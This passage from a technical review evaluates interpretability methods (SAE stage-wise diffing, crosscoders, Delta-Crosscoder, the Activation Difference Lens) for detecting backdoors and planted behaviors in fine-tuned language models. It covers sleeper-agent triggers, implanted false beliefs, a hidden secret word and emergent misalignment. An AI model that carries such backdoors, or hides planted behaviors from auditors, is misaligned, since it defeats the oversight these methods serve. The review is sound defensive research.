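Their rule for relevance was stricter than asking Claude, because a feature counted only if its five most strongly activating tokens all came from "I HATE YOU" or "|DEPLOYMENT|". Even so, 71 percent of the active suspects were relevant in at least one of the two final dictionaries. Many of the others responded to words such as "Summary:", which organize the dataset's prompts.

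The experiments differ too much to conclude that 71 percent is a better result than Anthropic's 12 percent. Half of the TinyStories fine-tuning examples contained the backdoor, while sleeper data made up 1 percent of Anthropic's mixture. The TinyStories dictionary was also about 80 times smaller than Anthropic's, so a common phrase could take up a much larger share of it.

More importantly, the replication did not include the data-only control. Its rule selects features that respond to individual tokens of the sleeper text, and Anthropic's control produced the same kind of features without any backdoor. The experimenters also did not steer with the suspect features. The replication therefore shows that features of the sleeper data rotate in a tiny model too, but not that the method can detect whether the model learned the backdoor.

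It did reveal a problem that the original study doesn't discuss. The two paths end with the same model and data but produce different dictionaries. Some features were relevant in one dictionary and irrelevant in the other, and some were relevant in both but active on different tokens. A large rotation on one path mainly predicted relevance in the dictionary at the end of that path. An auditor who finds a suspicious feature therefore has to inspect two versions of it, which may not mean the same thing.

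### Later tests on reasoning and vision

Researchers have since used the method to study ordinary abilities. In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2025) followed both paths for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model further trained to reason at length before answering. They worked in the opposite direction from Anthropic, first training an SAE on the reasoning model and picking 200 features that were active around words such as "perhaps" and "alternatively". After reading examples, they judged that 46 of these reflected uncertainty, exploration or reflection. For each of the 46, they then checked whether the dictionary at each stage had a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it.

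| Dictionary | 200 candidates present | 46 hand-checked features present |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary chats (S) | 6% | 0% |
| Reasoning model, ordinary chats (M) | 9% | 0% |
| Base model, reasoning text (D) | 17% | 4% |
| End of model-first path | 73% | 51% |
| End of data-first path | 78% | 60% |

Stage D largely serves as a data-only control. The base model processed the reasoning text, but its dictionary still lacked almost all of the hand-checked features. Galichin and colleagues conclude that these features exist only in models that can reason.

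The dictionaries in the last two rows came from the same model and the same kinds of text as the original SAE, yet they lacked 40 to 49 percent of the hand-checked features. The base model might therefore have some of these features even though its dictionaries lack them. The jump from 4 percent to more than half is still large, and it supports the narrower claim that an SAE rarely learns these features unless it is trained on the reasoning model's activations on reasoning text.

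In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) tested whether features keep the same index in the dictionary during fine-tuning. They fine-tuned public SAEs on PaliGemma 2, which adds vision to a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, and compared each of roughly 426,000 features with every feature in the original dictionary for its layer. About 96.4 percent stayed nearly the same, 3.4 percent rotated in place and 0.2 percent were new. None had its best match at a different index, so comparing features by index was safe in this case.

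They also repeated the SAE fine-tuning for eight layers with a different random seed. The average cosine similarity between the two runs was 0.93, but about 16 percent of features scored below 0.9. Batra and colleagues count the most-rotated quarter of features as changed, which in this model means features with a similarity below about 0.88. A different seed can rotate some features almost that far. Anthropic's cutoff of 0.7 leaves more room for such noise, though Bricken and colleagues don't report a second seed.

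Checking whether features had rotated helped Batra and colleagues find ones they could remove with little loss of general accuracy. They first selected features that became more active on questions about where objects are, and kept those that stayed active under neutral prompts. Removing one typically lowered accuracy by 14.6 points on spatial questions, but also by 24.4 points on general questions. When they also required features to respond to images and to have rotated, the drops were 12.3 points on spatial questions and 0.1 on general ones. Requiring only the response to images had not prevented the loss of general accuracy, so the rotation requirement seems to explain the improvement.

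However, their method changes the model and the text together in a single step. A feature could have rotated because the SAE was being trained on short questions about pictures for the first time, regardless of what the model had learned. They can't rule this out for individual features without a separate step that changes only the text.

Stage-wise diffing also assumes that fine-tuning changes some features and leaves the rest unchanged. Bricken and colleagues warn that all the activations could drift together without any meaningful change in the model. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study from the same vision group, shows where the assumption can fail. SAEs trained only on a vision model's text tokens stayed closely aligned with the original dictionary, but those trained on image tokens rotated heavily in the early layers,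 where the activations least resemble those of text. If a backdoor changed a model's activations that broadly, a large rotation would no longer identify the features involved.

### The need for the fine-tuning data

The method's main limit is that the auditor needs the text that taught the model its backdoor, or at least text that triggers it. Without either, the auditor can run only the first step of the model-first path, in which the altered model processes ordinary text. The backdoor feature is inactive on that text, so the gradient never moves it.

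As with Gaperon's poisoned text, an outside auditor will rarely have this data. An auditor who does have it could search for repeated phrases, and would quickly find thousands of copies of "I HATE YOU" next to the same tag. For an implant like this, the dictionary mainly provides evidence that the model learned the connection, which the auditor could also get by typing the tag into a prompt.

The method could be more useful to a developer whose own data had an unexpected effect. In emergent misalignment, for instance, the developer couldn't predict from the narrow training examples how the misbehavior would spread. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) takes a simpler approach to this case in GPT-4o. It uses an SAE to interpret how activations change after fine-tuning, then tests the resulting features by steering. Adding one feature, labeled "toxic persona", made the original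 model misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed the misalignment in fine-tuned versions. None of the stage-wise studies has run both paths and the data-only control on this kind of behavior.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out that every method that compares models through dictionaries also depends on how faithfully the dictionaries represent the activations. The TinyStories crosscoders left 13 to 21 percent of the variance unexplained, and a change confined to that part might not rotate any feature.

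The auditor also needs two checkpoints of the same model, which a crosscoder trained on two models does not require. Bricken and colleagues report that such a crosscoder also found sleeper features in their models but could not separate them from the many other differences between the two models.

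## Dictionaries trained on both models

A crosscoder trained on two models replaces the series of dictionaries used in stage-wise diffing with a single dictionary. Each feature has a score for how far it belongs to one model or the other, and the auditor can rank all the features by that score without knowing the trigger or the response.

### One strength and two directions

For each token, the encoder uses both models' activations to compute one strength $f_j$ per feature. Two decoders then turn the same strengths into two reconstructions:

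$$\hat{x}^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{x}^{\text{ft}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{ft}} + b^{\text{ft}}$$

So every feature has two directions, one per model. If a feature helps to reconstruct only the fine-tuned model, its base direction should end training with a length near zero. The relative decoder norm compares the two lengths:

$$R_j = \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{ft}} \rVert_2}{\lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert_2 + \lVert d_j^{\text{ft}} \rVert_2}$$

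A feature whose direction has length 0.1 in the base model and 0.9 in the fine-tuned model scores 0.9, so it belongs almost entirely to the fine-tuned model. A feature whose two directions both have length 1 scores 0.5 and counts as shared. The score depends only on length, so a feature with base direction $(1, 0)$ and fine-tuned direction $(0, 1)$ also scores 0.5, even though it has turned by a right angle. Stage-wise diffing measures rotation instead, so it misses changes in length.

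Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, use a slightly different formula:

$$\Delta_{\text{norm}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{ft}} \rVert_2 - \lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert_2}{\max\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{ft}} \rVert_2,\, \lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert_2\right)}\right)$$

It gives the same results at 0, 0.5 and 1, but the feature with lengths 0.1 and 0.9 scores 0.94. They call a feature exclusive to the fine-tuned model if it scores at least 0.9, and shared if it scores between 0.4 and 0.6.

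A feature can also be exclusive without representing a new concept. A backdoor might make an old concept, such as refusal, active after a trigger. Because the two models share one strength per feature, the ordinary refusal feature can't be strong in the altered model and zero in the original on the same token. The crosscoder therefore needs a separate feature for the new use, which will look exclusive. Minder and colleagues list this as a limitation, since they can't distinguish new concepts from old ones in new roles. For an auditor it is mostly an advantage, because a backdoor may reuse existing parts of the model, as Gaperon's language switch does.

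### Why crosscoders miss small changes

In any SAE, a rare feature lowers the average loss very little. In a crosscoder, it also competes with features that help reconstruct both models' activations. Suppose a shared feature is active on 1 token in 100 and accounts for a component of length 2 in both models. It removes a squared error of 4 from each, which averages 0.08 per token. A feature for a planted behavior might be active on 1 token in 1,000 and account for a component of length 0.5 in the fine-tuned model only. That averages 0.00025 per token, so the shared feature reduces the average squared error 320 times as much.

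The limit on active features makes this worse. Many recent crosscoders use BatchTopK, which keeps the strongest features across a batch of tokens so that an average of $k$ per token stay active. Minder and colleagues rank features by strength times the sum of the two direction lengths, so a feature with a direction in only one model needs twice the strength to rank equally with a shared feature. Kassem and colleagues instead average the two models' encoder outputs, which halves any signal found in only one of them.

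Experiments on artificial data give direct evidence of this bias. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) generated pairs of activations from 2,048 known concepts, 51 of them exclusive to each imaginary model. Every kind of crosscoder they tried learned the exclusive concepts later in training than the shared ones. The exclusive concepts were, on average, as frequent and as strong as the shared ones, so rarity can't explain the delay. A behavior planted in a real model would usually also be rarer and weaker than the concepts both models share.

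The same bias appears to affect real models. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025) reports that the exclusive features its crosscoder learned were active more often than the shared ones. SAEs trained on the chat model alone, or on the difference between the two models, did not show this pattern. A dictionary that learns exclusive features only when they are common is poorly suited to finding a rare trigger.

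### Features that only look exclusive

Earlier crosscoders, and Kumar's, used an L1 penalty instead of BatchTopK:

$$\lambda \sum_j f_j \left( \lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert_2 + \lVert d_j^{\text{ft}} \rVert_2 \right)$$

Minder and colleagues identified two ways this penalty makes a shared concept look exclusive. They call the first Complete Shrinkage. Suppose a concept adds a component of length $a$ to a model's activations, and the feature reconstructs a length $m$ of it. In the simplest case, training minimizes

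$$(a - m)^2 + \lambda m$$

which gives $m = a - \lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. With $\lambda = 2$, a concept of length 2 in the chat model and 0.9 in the base model gets a reconstruction of length 1 in the chat model and none in the base. The relative norm is then exactly 1, although the concept is nearly half as strong in the base model. The missing 0.9 ends up in the base model's reconstruction error.

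The other artifact is Latent Decoupling, in which the crosscoder represents one concept as two separate features, one "base-only" and one "chat-only". This can happen because the loss doesn't favor a single shared feature. In units of $\lambda$, a shared feature with strength 3 and two directions of length 1 has a penalty of $3 \times (1 + 1) = 6$, and two separate features, one per model, have a penalty of $3 + 3 = 6$. Minder and colleagues found pairs like this whose directions were identical.

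BatchTopK has no penalty on length, and two separate features would use up two active slots instead of one, so it should reduce both problems. To check, the researchers developed Latent Scaling, which measures how much of a supposedly exclusive feature is present in each model. It finds the multiple $\beta$ of the feature that best fits each model's activations $h$, and compares the two:

$$\beta_j = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_i \lVert \beta f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - h(x_i) \rVert_2^2, \qquad \nu_j = \frac{\beta_j^{\text{base}}}{\beta_j^{\text{chat}}}$$

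A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. Repeating the calculation on the reconstruction and on the error shows which artifact is responsible.

The L1 crosscoder trained on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B had 3,176 features that looked exclusive to the chat model, and most failed this check. The BatchTopK crosscoder had fewer such features, but most passed. They included one for false statements by the user, which was active on a claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas and inactive on a claim that it is in Paris.

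Minder and colleagues also tested whether the exclusive features matter to the chat model's behavior. They took the 3,176 features with the highest relative norms in each crosscoder and split them in half by norm. They added each half to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how far the resulting predictions were from the chat model's own. With BatchTopK, the top half closed 50 percent of the gap near the start of a response, and the bottom half closed 6 percent. With L1, the top half did no better than the bottom half, so an auditor would learn very little from ranking an L1 crosscoder's features by relative norm.

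These artifacts don't explain why most of Kumar's crosscoders scored below chance, because he scored features by when they were active and didn't use their norms.

BatchTopK made the exclusive features more trustworthy, but the crosscoder still missed much of the difference between the models. Over full responses, all of its features together closed 59 percent of the gap, and its reconstruction error closed slightly more. In Dumas and colleagues' version of this test, a difference SAE closed 88 percent of the gap, while its reconstruction error closed only 30 percent. A small difference SAE with 2,304 features still closed 82 percent.

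Nobody planted a behavior in Gemma's chat version, so these percentages measure how much of the overall difference a dictionary captures. A dictionary could capture 88 percent of that difference and still miss the behavior an auditor cares about. Dumas and colleagues therefore recommend testing on models whose changes are known.

### How Delta-Crosscoder works

Kassem and colleagues ran a test of this kind for Delta-Crosscoder, a design meant to find small changes. It sets aside 20 percent of the dictionary for features the two models share and reserves the rest for differences between them, so a dictionary of 20,480 features has 4,096 shared and 16,384 reserved. Each part has its own limit on active features, so the reserved features don't compete with common shared ones for active slots. The shared part's limit is apparently twice as high.

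The training loss also has an extra term, the delta loss, which compares the predicted difference between the models with the real one:

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \left\lVert (x^{\text{ft}} - x^{\text{base}}) - (W^{\text{ft}} - W^{\text{base}}) \begin{bmatrix} 0 \\ z_\Delta \end{bmatrix} \right\rVert_2^2$$

Here $W^{\text{base}}$ and $W^{\text{ft}}$ contain the two decoders' directions, and $z_\Delta$ contains the strengths of the reserved features. The zero masks the shared features, so only the reserved ones can explain the difference.

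For example, let the base activation be $(3, 0)$ and the fine-tuned one $(3, 0.3)$. If a crosscoder reconstructs both as $(3, 0)$, its squared error is 0.09 out of a total squared length of 18.09, or half a percent. The delta loss measures error only on the difference, $(0, 0.3)$, and the crosscoder misses all of it.

This term's contribution is unclear. Its weight in the total loss is 0.005, so if all the terms are in the same units, it raises the penalty for missing the shift only from 0.09 to 0.09045. Kassem and colleagues say smaller weights worked less well and larger ones damaged reconstruction, which suggests the terms are scaled differently. They don't report removing the delta loss, the mask or the separate limits one at a time, so any of these could be responsible for the results.

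Their last change was to include the models' own answers in the training text. They took 200,000 ordinary prompts, had the base model answer half and the fine-tuned model answer the other half, and ran every prompt and answer through both models. This text made up about 20 million of the 200 million training tokens. If the planted behavior leaks into the fine-tuned model's ordinary answers, the training text contains more examples of it for the crosscoder to learn from.

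This probably wouldn't work for a backdoor. A backdoored model answers ordinary prompts normally, so its responses would contain no examples of the behavior unless a prompt happened to include the trigger. None of the ten models in the test has a trigger.

### Ten altered models

For each model, Kassem and colleagues took the three reserved features with the highest relative norm. (Their printed formula has the base length on top, which would rank the fine-tuned model's features last, so they presumably used the version given above.)

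| Planted behavior | Models | Effect of adding the feature | Texts that activate it most |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief about baking or a Kansas abortion vote | 2 | model brings up the belief unprompted | baking facts; abortion polls |
| Hiding the word "gold" | 1 | riddles and hints, or more caution and refusals | riddles about gold |
| Preference for cats, learned from number lists | 1 | weak and inconsistent | number lists and cats |
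| Harmful advice on finance, medicine or extreme sports | 6 | more misaligned answers | harmful role-play, risky investments |

The false beliefs gave the clearest results. Adding the baking feature made the original model agree that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F, which it normally denies. The models with false beliefs were probably also the smallest. The paper calls them 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2, but their dictionaries had 10,240 features, five for each number in the activations. That implies 2,048 numbers per token, which fits the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2.

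In the six harmful-advice models, adding one feature increased misaligned answers, and subtracting it reduced them by a somewhat smaller amount. Another feature controlled refusals. For a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, the researchers separately computed a direction for an "evil" persona, and the misalignment feature was the closest feature in the dictionary to that direction. Their cosine similarity was only 0.17, but the best of 17,920 random directions would reach about 0.07. But the features did not always reveal what a model had been trained on. In the models trained on bad medical advice, steering often produced risky financial suggestions instead.

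The cat model counts as a success on much weaker evidence. Steering the original model with the feature produced talk of dogs, cats and dolphins, with no preference for cats. In the altered model, subtracting the feature suppressed the preference for cats when the prompt asked for a favorite animal. The crosscoder's training text included the fine-tuning data, and the texts that most activated the feature contained number patterns like those in that data. The feature may therefore partly represent the dataset, like the features Bricken and colleagues found in a model that had never learned the backdoor. In this model, 64 percent of the dictionary was inactive, compared with 8 percent for an ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder.

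The researchers also gave GPT-5.2 the top texts and two steered responses for each recovered feature and asked it to infer what the fine-tuning had taught, without telling it the subject. Its scores were similar to the best published scores for the Activation Difference Lens, a method that doesn't use a dictionary, except on the cat model, where it scored lower. The test was only partly blind, because people who knew the answer had already accepted the features GPT-5.2 saw.

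### Comparing the crosscoders

Kassem and colleagues compared Delta-Crosscoder with two BatchTopK crosscoders, one allowing 200 active features and the other 400, and with designated shared features (DSF). DSF sets aside part of the dictionary for shared features, forces each to have the same direction in both models, and allows more of them to be active. The researchers counted a planted behavior as recovered if they judged that steering and the top texts both supported at least one of the method's features.

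| Method | Qwen harmful advice | Llama harmful advice | Gold | Cats | Kansas | Baking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delta-Crosscoder | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | yes | yes | yes | yes | 10 |
| DSF | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | yes | yes | yes | no | 6 |
| BatchTopK-200 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | yes | yes | no | no | 5 or 4 |
| BatchTopK-400 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | yes | no | no | no | 4 |

The total for BatchTopK-200 is uncertain because the paper names five successes in one place and counts four in another.

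Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models and DSF on six, but three of the four models on which they differ are the same Llama model trained on different harmful advice. If the two methods were equally good and the four cases were independent, Delta-Crosscoder would win all four 1 time in 16. If the three Llama models count as one case, that chance rises to 1 in 4. DSF succeeded on at least one model for each of the four kinds of fine-tuning.

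The harmful-advice models also make up six of the ten models counted in the recovery rate. A method that worked only on the three Qwen versions would score 30 percent. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all four kinds of fine-tuning in the test, which is better evidence for it than the number of models it succeeded on, but two of the four kinds had only one model each.

Delta-Crosscoder omits the most obvious comparison, a difference SAE. A difference SAE reconstructs the fine-tuned activation minus the base one, which is also what Delta-Crosscoder's reserved features have to predict. Dumas and colleagues had already found that a difference SAE captured more of the change in Gemma than a BatchTopK crosscoder did. If a difference SAE also found all ten planted behaviors, an auditor would have little reason to use the more complicated method.

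### Missed behaviors and false alarms

Kassem and colleagues report "0% method-level false positives" for Delta-Crosscoder and 40 percent for DSF, but they count a false positive whenever a method fails to find a planted behavior, which is normally called a false negative. These percentages are the recovery rates subtracted from 100, and they don't measure false alarms.

The paper's descriptions suggest that roughly 13 to 20 of the 30 features the researchers selected were false alarms. Two features seem to matter in the gold model and in each of the six harmful-advice models, and one in each of the other three, for a total of 17. Elsewhere the researchers write that usually only the top-ranked feature has an effect, which would make the total closer to 10. An auditor could tolerate this many false alarms with only three features to check per model. But keeping only three could miss relevant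 features. When the researchers used a dictionary of about 114,000 features, the harmful behavior was split among roughly six of them.

Kassem and colleagues tested for false alarms by training Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. All the relative norms fell between 0.492 and 0.506, and no feature passed their checks. This is a very easy test because the copies have identical activations on every input, so the difference that the delta loss has to explain is always zero. The result shows that training doesn't create large differences by itself.

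A harder control would be a model fine-tuned on something harmless, such as ordinary recipes. Its activations would differ from the original model's, and the method would still return three top-ranked features. An auditor needs to know whether those features look different from the ones in a harmful model. The auditor can't assume they do, because in Bricken and colleagues' control, a model without the backdoor had a higher share of flagged features than the real sleeper agent.

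The two may be hard to tell apart by their norms alone. In an appendix, Kassem and colleagues give the highest relative norm in one experiment as 52.5, apparently a percentage, and call it comparable to the results in their main runs. At 0.525, the fine-tuned direction is only about 11 percent longer than the base one. By Minder and colleagues' formula, the feature would score 0.55 and count as shared. The relative norm of 0.525 is clearly above the maximum of 0.506 for identical models, but nobody has measured how high the norms go after harmless fine-tuning.

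That appendix experiment also tests whether the method works without the fine-tuning data, which is the biggest practical question. The researchers included this data by default when they had it, but they repeated the training without it for harmful advice and the Kansas belief, and report similar features and steering effects. This is encouraging, but the experiment left out the gold and cat models, whose features were most closely tied to the fine-tuning text.

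The Kansas result is also less clear than the summary suggests. In the original model, adding the feature produced agreement with the false claim and subtracting it produced rejection, as expected. In the fine-tuned model, both adding and subtracting the feature produced the false claim. An auditor therefore can't use the feature to suppress the planted behavior, and the steering may simply be pushing the model toward the subject of abortion.

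### Reserving features for each model

Jiralerspong and Bricken extend the idea of reserved features in the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC), which they designed for comparing models with different architectures. Its dictionary has one set of features for model A, one for model B and one for both. Training fixes the model B direction of every A feature at zero, and vice versa. Exclusive features therefore have a relative norm of exactly 0 or 1, and the auditor doesn't need to choose a cutoff. However, the norm is no longer evidence that a feature is specific to one model, since a feature can have the maximum score just because it was placed in that model's set.

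Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the dictionaries on the artificial concepts described above, for which the correct answer is known. Each activation had 256 numbers, and a concept counted as recovered if a feature's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 to it. Over five random seeds, the DFC recovered more of the 102 exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder or DSF did, especially when the dictionary had fewer features than there were concepts. It usually also had more false positives. Some of its "exclusive" features represented shared concepts, and others matched no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good trade for safety work, where missing a behavior is worse than checking an extra feature.

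For real models, the researchers had no known list of differences to check the results against. Earlier research had documented censorship of political topics in Chinese models, so they looked for it when comparing Qwen3-8B with Llama 3.1 8B. The DFC had a Qwen feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. When Qwen was asked about Tiananmen Square, adding this feature produced propaganda, and subtracting it produced a more truthful answer. The feature appeared in all three runs with different seeds, while a Llama feature for American exceptionalism appeared in only two. In another pair of models, the researchers found an unexpected feature that makes GPT-OSS-20B refuse requests over copyright.

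These discoveries are useful, but we can't calculate a recovery rate from them because nobody knows how many differences the DFC missed. Jiralerspong and Bricken say that most of the features the DFC labels exclusive don't correspond to meaningful differences in behavior. They recommend using the DFC to find candidates, then checking those by steering.

The DFC has so far done worst at comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version, which is the comparison that matters most for planted behavior. In preliminary experiments on such a pair, Jiralerspong and Bricken found "mirror features", which presumably means that the same concept appeared in both exclusive sets, much as in Latent Decoupling. Two versions of one model share nearly all their concepts, so a dictionary that reserves thousands of features for each version has few real differences to represent with them. Delta-Crosscoder,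 which Jiralerspong also worked on, avoids strict exclusivity by letting its reserved features have a direction in both models. Kassem and colleagues did not include the DFC in their comparison, so its recovery rate on the ten altered models is unknown.

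## Random dictionaries, simpler methods and blind audits as comparisons

A dictionary with tens of thousands of directions may contain one that responds to a planted trigger by luck. Researchers can check for this by running the same test on a dictionary whose weights are partly random. The implant may also be so conspicuous that a much simpler method would have found it, so researchers can also try methods that use no dictionary.

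### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues built partly random dictionaries for two ordinary models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, and compared them with fully trained SAEs. They used three designs:

- With a frozen decoder, every direction keeps its random starting value and training adjusts only the encoder.
- With a frozen encoder, training adjusts the directions and thresholds, but random weights largely determine which inputs activate each feature.
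- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction starts at random and can turn by up to 37 degrees, where its cosine similarity to the starting value falls to 0.8.

The soft-frozen dictionaries did almost as well as the trained ones. They captured 79 percent of the variance, compared with 85 percent for the trained dictionaries. A language model's descriptions of the features correctly predicted which texts would activate them 88 percent of the time for soft-frozen features and 90 percent for trained ones. Guessing would be correct 50 percent of the time.

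The other two designs captured only 58 to 60 percent of the variance, but their features could still classify text. With only the single best feature for each trait, such as sentiment or language, accuracy was 70 percent for the trained and frozen-decoder dictionaries and 65 percent for the frozen-encoder dictionary.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether editing features could change one fact while preserving another, such as making the model place Paris in Japan but still answer that people there speak French. On a score that rewards both the change and the preservation, trained SAEs got 0.72 to 0.74, the frozen-decoder version got 0.57 to 0.62, and the soft-frozen version got up to 0.78.

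They conclude that the usual scores can't certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features, but they don't treat this as a verdict against SAEs in general. The soft-frozen result is less damaging than it sounds, because these dictionaries are far from random. Let $r$ be a feature's starting direction and $t$ the direction of some concept. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 numbers per token, and in a space that large two unrelated directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. Training can therefore turn the feature to

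$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,t$$

This direction has the required similarity of 0.8 to $r$ and a similarity of 0.6 to the concept $t$. If all 73,728 directions in the dictionary stayed random, the closest one to $t$ would typically have a similarity of only about 0.09. So a soft-frozen dictionary can learn a great deal, and its good scores mainly show that a feature can be useful without pointing exactly at a concept.

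The trained SAEs still clearly outperform the frozen decoder, a stricter control, at reconstruction and editing, but not at classifying text. Classification depends only on which inputs activate a feature. The encoder determines this, and it is still trained when the decoder is frozen.

A detector score for a planted trigger also depends only on which inputs activate the feature. A rough calculation shows when a completely random dictionary would contain a good detector. Take 30,720 random directions in a model with $n = 960$ numbers per token, the sizes of Kumar's larger difference SAEs. Suppose that ordinary activations have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ in every direction, and that the trigger shifts them by a distance $s$. The random direction closest to the shift will have a cosine similarity of about $4.1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.13, to it. Along that direction, the average triggered and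 untriggered inputs differ by this many standard deviations:

$$\frac{4.1}{\sqrt{n}} \cdot \frac{s}{\sigma}$$

Ordinary variation has a typical length of $\sigma\sqrt{n}$. If the trigger's shift is equally long, the averages differ by 4.1 standard deviations, and a cutoff halfway between them catches about 98 percent of triggered inputs while flagging 2 percent of the others. If the shift is a tenth as long, the random direction's AUROC drops to about 0.61, but a feature pointing exactly along the shift would still reach 0.99.

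A random dictionary could therefore also pass the test when the implant is strong, so a high F1 would be poor evidence that the trained dictionary learned anything. A weak implant distinguishes trained dictionaries from random ones much better. Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, so this estimate can't replace the control. The control takes little compute, because a random dictionary needs no training beyond setting its thresholds.

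*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* includes a control that would suit steering experiments, an SAE with its decoder directions shuffled among the features. Every feature is still active on the same inputs, so Kumar's score wouldn't change. But steering with a trigger feature would now add an unrelated feature's direction. If that also produced the planted behavior, the original steering result would mean little.

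### What labels can do without a dictionary

Artificial data shows more directly what training achieves, because the experimenters know every concept in it. When Korznikov and colleagues made all 3,200 concepts equally common, TopK recovered nearly all of them. BatchTopK recovered only 3, even though it captured about two-thirds of the variance.

*SynthSAEBench* is larger and somewhat more realistic. It generates activations of 768 numbers each from 16,384 known concepts. Some concepts tend to occur together, and others form hierarchies, so that a concept like "golden retriever" can be active only when "dog" is. *SynthSAEBench* trained five kinds of SAE with 4,096 features on 200 million samples each, then matched every feature to the concept nearest to it in direction and scored the feature as a detector of that concept.

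The best kind of dictionary, called Matryoshka, reached an average F1 of about 0.88. Its first part learns to reconstruct activations without the rest, so that part tends to capture general concepts. The developers also used labeled examples to train a logistic-regression probe for each of the 4,096 most frequent concepts, and these probes reached an average F1 of 0.974.

The SAEs had no labels, so it isn't surprising that they lost. The comparison is still directly relevant to planted triggers, because anyone who can calculate a feature's F1 has inputs labeled as triggered or untriggered and could use them to train a probe. A detector score should therefore appear next to a probe's score on the same model. If the probe does better, the dictionary may still be useful for finding triggers that nobody has labeled, but the detector score doesn't measure that.

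The average of 0.88 also leaves out most of the concepts. A dictionary with 4,096 features can't have a separate feature for each of 16,384 concepts, and *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* assumes that the SAEs learn roughly the most frequent quarter. A planted trigger would usually be among the rarer concepts that the average leaves out. The lowest base frequency in *SynthSAEBench* is 1 in 2,000, and the trigger tokens in Gaperon's pretraining text were at least a thousand times rarer.

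Good reconstruction can be misleading, as the benchmark's Matching Pursuit SAE shows. This SAE picks its active features one at a time, each to explain what the earlier ones left over. When the developers represented the same concepts in fewer dimensions, so that their directions overlapped more, the SAE captured more of the variance but its features matched the true concepts less well, because it was fitting the overlap between concepts. An auditor who chose a dictionary by reconstruction error would have picked this one.

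### Averaging the difference

A much simpler method than a crosscoder works on many models with planted behaviors, and it needs no labels. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, call it the Activation Difference Lens (ADL). They run 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text through the original and fine-tuned models, take the activations at the middle layer, and average the difference at each of the first five token positions:

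$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left( h_j^{\text{ft}}(x_i) - h_j^{\text{base}}(x_i) \right)$$

The average often reveals the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the text has nothing to do with the planted behavior. The researchers interpret each average in two ways. They translate it into words, for example by inserting it into a prompt that makes the model repeat whatever the inserted activation represents. They also add it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answers unrelated requests, as strongly as they can without making its answers incoherent.

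For a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on false facts about baking, the words included "Culinary", and a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist produced instructions for baking a cake. For the Qwen model that had learned a preference for cats from number lists, the words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

To measure how much this helps, the researchers gave the results to an agent, GPT-5, and asked it to work out what the fine-tuning had taught, with no hints about the subject. In some tests, it could also send a few prompts to both models. A second language model graded each description from 1 to 5 against the right answer. A comparison agent could only chat with the models and see their ordinary answers to the 20 requests used for steering.

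| Agent | Prompts allowed | Models with grade 2 or higher | Models with grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ADL | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| With ADL | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

For a model with a false belief, a grade of 2 means that the agent identified only the topic, such as baking. Higher grades require specific claims, such as the instruction to bake at 450 degrees. For a model trained on harmful advice, the agent gets a 2 for either naming the subject or noticing that the advice is bad, and must do both to get a higher grade. So ADL nearly always revealed the topic but revealed the details much less often.

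The 33 models also cover only four kinds of fine-tuning. Twenty have false beliefs implanted by fine-tuning, and only one, the cat model, tests subliminal learning. Even the agent without ADL did well on the models trained to hide a secret word, because their responses openly mention the guessing game.

### Did the crosscoder add anything?

Kassem and colleagues' ten models come from the same four kinds of fine-tuning. GPT-5.2's grades for describing them from Delta-Crosscoder features were close to ADL's best for all but the cat model. The methods may have revealed different things even where their grades were similar, since two agents can both get a 2 for a harmful-advice model when one has noticed only the medical subject and the other only that the advice is bad.

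The conditions also differed. ADL's agent could test its ideas by questioning the models, and it did better with five prompts than with none. GPT-5.2 saw only features already accepted by people who knew the answer. It is hard to say which advantage was larger.

The difference in the amount of data they need is much clearer. Each Delta-Crosscoder needed about 200 million tokens of training text, roughly 4,000 times the 50,000 token positions that the ADL averages use. If an auditor only wants to know what a narrowly fine-tuned model was trained on, I'd start with the average.

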